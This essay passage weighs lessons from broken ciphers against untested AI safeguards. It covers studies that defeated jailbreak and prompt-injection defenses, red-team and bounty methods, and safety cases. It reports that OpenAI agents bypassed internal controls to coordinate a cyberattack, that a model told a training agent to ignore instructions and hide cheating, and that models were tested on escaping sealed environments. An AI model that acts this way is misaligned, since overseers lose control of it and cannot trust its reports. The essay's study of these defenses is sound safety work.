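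Browser makers could force this change because visitors to a website that ignored them would see a warning. Delay therefore hurt the site's owner, who could fix the problem by requesting a new certificate. Replacement was also fairly easy, since certificates expire after a few years anyway and most software already supported SHA-256. The forged certificate of 2008 had shown what a collision could do, and browser makers could use published cost estimates to judge how soon they had to act.

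The new certificates still caused problems for some users. In 2015 Facebook and Cloudflare objected that tens of millions of people, many in poorer countries, had old phones or computers that couldn't read them. Payment companies asked for exceptions because their card terminals had the same limitation, and browser makers allowed a few in 2016. The terminals were hard to update, and browser warnings had no effect on them.

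## Should this record lower confidence in untested AI safeguards?

Cryptographers could estimate what an attack on SHA-1 would cost, but nobody can do the same for most AI safeguards, the measures that are supposed to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training, filters, monitoring and containment. The argument that the history of broken ciphers should worry AI developers has four steps:

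1. Designers' confidence has been a poor guide to whether a system was secure.
2. Confidence was best justified for systems that capable attackers had tried hard to break.
3. Many AI safeguards have not faced attackers as capable as the ones they must stop.
4. We should therefore trust those safeguards less than their developers' assurances suggest.

The attackers in the third step include people who want an AI system's help with a crime. They may also include the system itself, if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A safeguard against future systems is especially hard to test because those systems don't exist yet.

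### Yudkowsky's version and a practitioner's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a version of this argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to work one out. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes more from the search than from any hostility behind it, because any process that selects strongly for some result can push a system into rare states that its designers never considered.

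He also contrasts two ways to protect a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines someone reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key, then perhaps encrypt that key and hide another. But a bug that lets an attacker read the whole disk exposes every hidden key. A programmer with what Schneier calls a security mindset stores only hashes of the passwords, so the system's safety doesn't depend on keeping the file secret.

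Yudkowsky applies this to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. Its developers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval. They then don't have to guess how fast it could improve, because this is safe at any speed as long as the stop works.

In *Security Mindset*, a security tester who writes as elspood reaches similar conclusions from more than 20 years of experience. One client received the same vulnerability report every year because its programmers kept writing filters against elspood's latest attack instead of fixing the cause. Elspood says the software industry needed many examples of that kind of flaw before people understood the right fix, but expects AI developers to see few examples of the worst failures before one does enormous damage. After years of looking for ways to eliminate whole classes of flaws, elspood found workable methods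 for only about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities.

### How much a passed review is worth

Neither writer estimates how likely a given safeguard is to fail, but an example shows how much the chance that a tested design is flawed depends on the quality of the testing. Suppose 40 out of 100 designs have a serious flaw, and a review finds 70 percent of the flaws and never rejects a sound design. It rejects 28 of the flawed designs and passes the other 12, along with the 60 sound ones. A design that passes is still flawed with probability 12/72, or 0.17. If the review finds only 10 percent of the flaws, it passes 36 flawed designs and the 60 sound ones, so the probability is 36/96, or 0.38, which is only slightly lower than the 0.40 for a design that was never reviewed.

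These inputs are illustrative. Nearly half of the first entries in NIST's post-quantum competition failed, so 40 percent is a reasonable guess for the failure rate of new public-key schemes, but nobody knows the rate for AI safeguards. The table shows the result for other starting values.

| Share of designs with a flaw | Still flawed after a review that finds 10% | Still flawed after a review that finds 70% |
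|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% |
| 40% | 38% | 17% |
| 80% | 78% | 55% |

An optimist and a pessimist who disagree completely about the first column can still agree that when a safeguard passes a weak review, it should barely change their confidence in it.

A second review helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the original example, another team that finds 70 percent of the remaining flaws would leave 3.6 flawed designs among 63.6, or 6 percent. If the second team only repeats the first team's attempts, the flawed share stays at 17 percent. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review before an AI model found a symmetry that nobody had exploited.

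### How AI defenses did against serious attacks

Researchers have twice tested groups of published AI defenses that had done well in their designers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. They were designed to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, from attackers who cause wrong labels with changes too small for people to notice. The researchers, one of whom had helped break A5/1 and WEP, completely defeated six defenses and partly defeated a seventh. Classifiers using the six labeled at most 9 percent of the altered images correctly. A classifier using one of the remaining two still labeled 47 percent correctly, and the attacks did not contradict the claims of that defense's designers. The researchers left out two other defenses that came with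 mathematical guarantees.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for twelve defenses for language models. Some try to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material. Others try to stop prompt injections, in which text from an outsider makes a model act against its user.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses tested | 9 | 12 |
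| Designers' own results | Claimed to resist attackers with full access | Near-zero attack success for most |
| Results of the new tests | 6 defeated, 1 partly defeated | Over 90% attack success against most |

None of the twelve defenses was robust. Two of them had let through as few as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95 percent of attacks designed specifically for them succeeded. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of the two and 178 on the other.

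The designers' tests were even weaker than the review in the worked example that finds 10 percent of flaws. We can't infer from these results how often AI safeguards fail in general, because the researchers chose which defenses to attack and assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full access to the model. A company that watches its users and bans suspicious ones may do better. The two studies also share an author, Nicholas Carlini, so they aren't fully independent.

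In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini used his field's experience to warn people who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. According to Willison (2024), he said it was relatively easy to make a model look aligned. A model may refuse a blunt request for help killing everyone, but comply when the request is reworded.

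Containment has also failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and coordinated a cyberattack involving the software platform Hugging Face, and the public later learned of other incidents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

### Are famous failures a fair sample?

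We can't calculate a failure rate from a history of broken systems, because it omits most of the systems that held and any breaks that are still secret. Researchers also get more attention for breaking a system than for reporting that it held.

The first step of the argument, that confidence doesn't separate good designs from bad ones, doesn't depend on a failure rate. Checking it requires looking at the designs that survived as well as those that were broken. AES has survived and SIKE was broken, but both teams offered their designs as secure, so a user couldn't have chosen between them based on the teams' confidence.

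Many systems have held, including RSA, AES and SHA-2. Their survival counts against the claim that every safeguard will fail, but the argument above doesn't make that claim. All three earned trust by withstanding capable attackers. Users can also see how much safety margin SHA-256 has left from attacks on shortened versions of it. AI safeguards have no agreed measure of safety margin, so a developer may not notice that attacks are getting closer to succeeding.

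SIGABA is a better counterexample because it remained unbroken without facing anything like Bletchley Park, and its designers' codebreaking experience helped. This suggests that a developer deserves some credit for employing people who have defeated similar safeguards, even before anyone has tested the new one. The credit is only partial because the same designers also produced SIGCUM.

Governments wanted weak export ciphers, so A5/2 and TEA1 are little evidence of whether designers overestimate their own work. MIFARE Classic was weak partly because of cost constraints. We should drop such cases from the evidence for designers' overconfidence, but Enigma, WEP's nonces, WPA2, Rainbow and SIKE remain.

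The deliberate weaknesses still matter to people who rely on a safeguard they cannot inspect. AI companies also face pressure to save money and release products quickly. Elspood found that the strength of leaders' support for security work, including through pay and promotion, best predicted how many security defects an organization produced.

### Does a trained model contain an adversary?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues that computer security is a poor model for training AI. Attackers look for weaknesses in a computer network, but training a model is a mathematical process with no opponent in it. He says most activities, including raising children, go better when people don't treat each other as enemies. Pope accepts that a deployed model may have hostile users and that a system with bad goals would be a real adversary to its developers, but he thinks they can train systems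 without such goals.

His objection doesn't apply to jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the attackers are people. It is much stronger against the idea that the model itself will look for gaps in its safeguards, but there are three replies.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* starts with developers' assumptions about what a system will learn. If an assumption is false, a system more intelligent than its developers may discover this. The developers would then be safer if the system were less capable, as they would be if they faced an adversary, even though nobody intended an attack.

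*where does adversarial pressure come from* gives the example of developers removing a dangerous subject from the training data. This leaves a gap in the remaining text, and a capable enough model might work out what is missing.

The third reply, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, argues that training could accidentally produce a system that wants influence, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how often this would happen. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would also perform well, because performing well is a good way to get it.

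These replies explain how an adversary could arise even if no one has hostile intent. They are mostly thought experiments, but there is now some direct evidence. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, according to The Business Times, an unreleased model told an agent in training to ignore the company's instructions and hide its cheating. OpenAI warned that such reports don't show how common the behavior is. So Pope may be right about most training, but developers can't assume he is right about all of it.

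*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* objects that ordinary programs are rigid and have to hit a narrow target, while trained models are flexible and many kinds of mind might count as aligned. This is a fair point about accidental errors but a weaker one about deliberate attacks, since the program in Yudkowsky's example also handles nearly every random input correctly. The writer expected ordinary engineering to solve prompt injection, but several of the twelve defenses that failed in 2025 were attempts to do that.

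### When is an occasional failure acceptable?

Cryptographers usually treat one successful attack as a failure of the whole system, because one stolen key can expose everything. Many AI harms are less serious. Users may accept a chatbot that is rude once in 10,000 answers, as banks accept some fraud.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked in fraud prevention argued that moderate security precautions may make more sense than the elaborate ones experts want. The reader said that fraud costs a typical company a tiny fraction of its budget, and that only losses about a hundred times larger would put it out of business. Another reader replied that small holes should still worry a company, because it can't be sure they will stay small.

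A low failure rate protects much better against accidents than against a determined attacker. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. If each failed attempt also carries a 10 percent chance of a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9 percent. Monitoring can make an imperfect filter useful for many purposes, but 9 percent is far too high if one success could kill thousands of people.

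Developers can also repair safeguards after they fail. A company can update a chatbot that runs on its own servers much faster than a transit agency can replace its cards, although it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Repairs may achieve little if the company only blocks the most recent attack, as elspood's client did.

Yudkowsky agrees that fixing flaws as they appear is often the best use of limited resources. In the sequel, he imagines a company whose drones buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company could fix flaws as they appeared if it had enough money to cover everything the drones carried in a day, and if someone checked paper receipts against the computer's records every evening. Its losses would then be limited, and it would notice them in time. Neither condition holds for a failure that can't be reversed, such as a system escaping human control for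 good or helping someone release a deadly virus, so a safeguard against such a failure has to work the first time it faces a real attack.

### Red teams, bounties and evaluators

In September 2026, Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, said decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies can examine. He also said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

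Red teams provide one kind of evidence by attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a flaw, but a failed one shows only that a particular team, with its skills, time and access, didn't find a way through. The team should therefore report its effort along with the result, as cryptographers have asked AI companies to do for ciphers.

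Developers can also use AI models as attackers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet from sealed training environments, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, because the attackers are as capable as the models the environment has to contain today. It can't show that the environment will contain a more capable model next year, and a model that recognizes the test may not try its hardest.

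Bounties, or rewards for reporting flaws, draw on a wider range of people than a single team does. Elspood doubts that more than a few complex programs could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout, so an AI safeguard that lasted that long would have passed a serious test. The reward has to be large enough to interest capable people, and they need a realistic chance of collecting it. A reader of Yudkowsky's sequel complained that companies often refuse to pay for flaws that seem unimportant to the person in charge.

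Even a large unclaimed reward doesn't prove that a system is secure. The bitcoin in Coldcard wallets was in effect a bounty of tens of millions of dollars, yet the flaw existed for more than five years before thieves took the money. We also learn little from a jailbreak bounty about what a model might do without a hostile user.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can inspect its models, records and procedures. They can find failed tests that the company didn't publish, and check whether staff use a safeguard as its documents describe. Such a check would have exposed a problem like Coldcard's, where the software never called the hardware generator. But access doesn't make an evaluator a skilled attacker, and a company that can withdraw access has some power over what the evaluator reports.

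Government testers have more independence but may lack time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, before a company releases an advanced model. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. A release might mean that the model passed or that the testers ran out of time, so the public would need to know which.

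### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it.

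Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue contains a small example of the reasoning involved. A programmer who claims that nobody can guess a password should replace the claim with statements that somebody can check:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of randomness.
- The system allows one guess per second on each connection.
- No attack lasts more than a month.
- No attacker opens more than 300,000 connections.

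A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so an attacker can make at most 7.8 × 10^11 guesses. There are about 1.1 × 10^15 equally likely passwords, so the attacker has less than one chance in 1,000 of guessing the right one. A critic can dispute each statement separately, for example by pointing out that users choose predictable passwords.

AI developers can't yet write most of their arguments this way. Yudkowsky tried for a trained model and conceded that his statement was still too vague. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the new abilities that appear at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines recommend combining alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the details include records that agents can't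 alter, checks on whether a model detects that it is being tested, and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to models already in use.

A safety case can list a developer's assumptions, but it can't show that the list is complete. The security proofs for WPA2 were correct but didn't cover the step between the handshake and the encryption. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue, so someone else has to look for missing assumptions.

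The hardest assumption to check may be that different safeguards fail independently. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolated environments alone, and it now combines several layers of protection. Suppose three layers each fail to stop one dangerous action in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail for only one action in 1,000. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of a flaw that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator password, the chance that all three fail is about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times higher. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this shared weakness, so a red team needs permission to attack the whole system, including the administrators' accounts.
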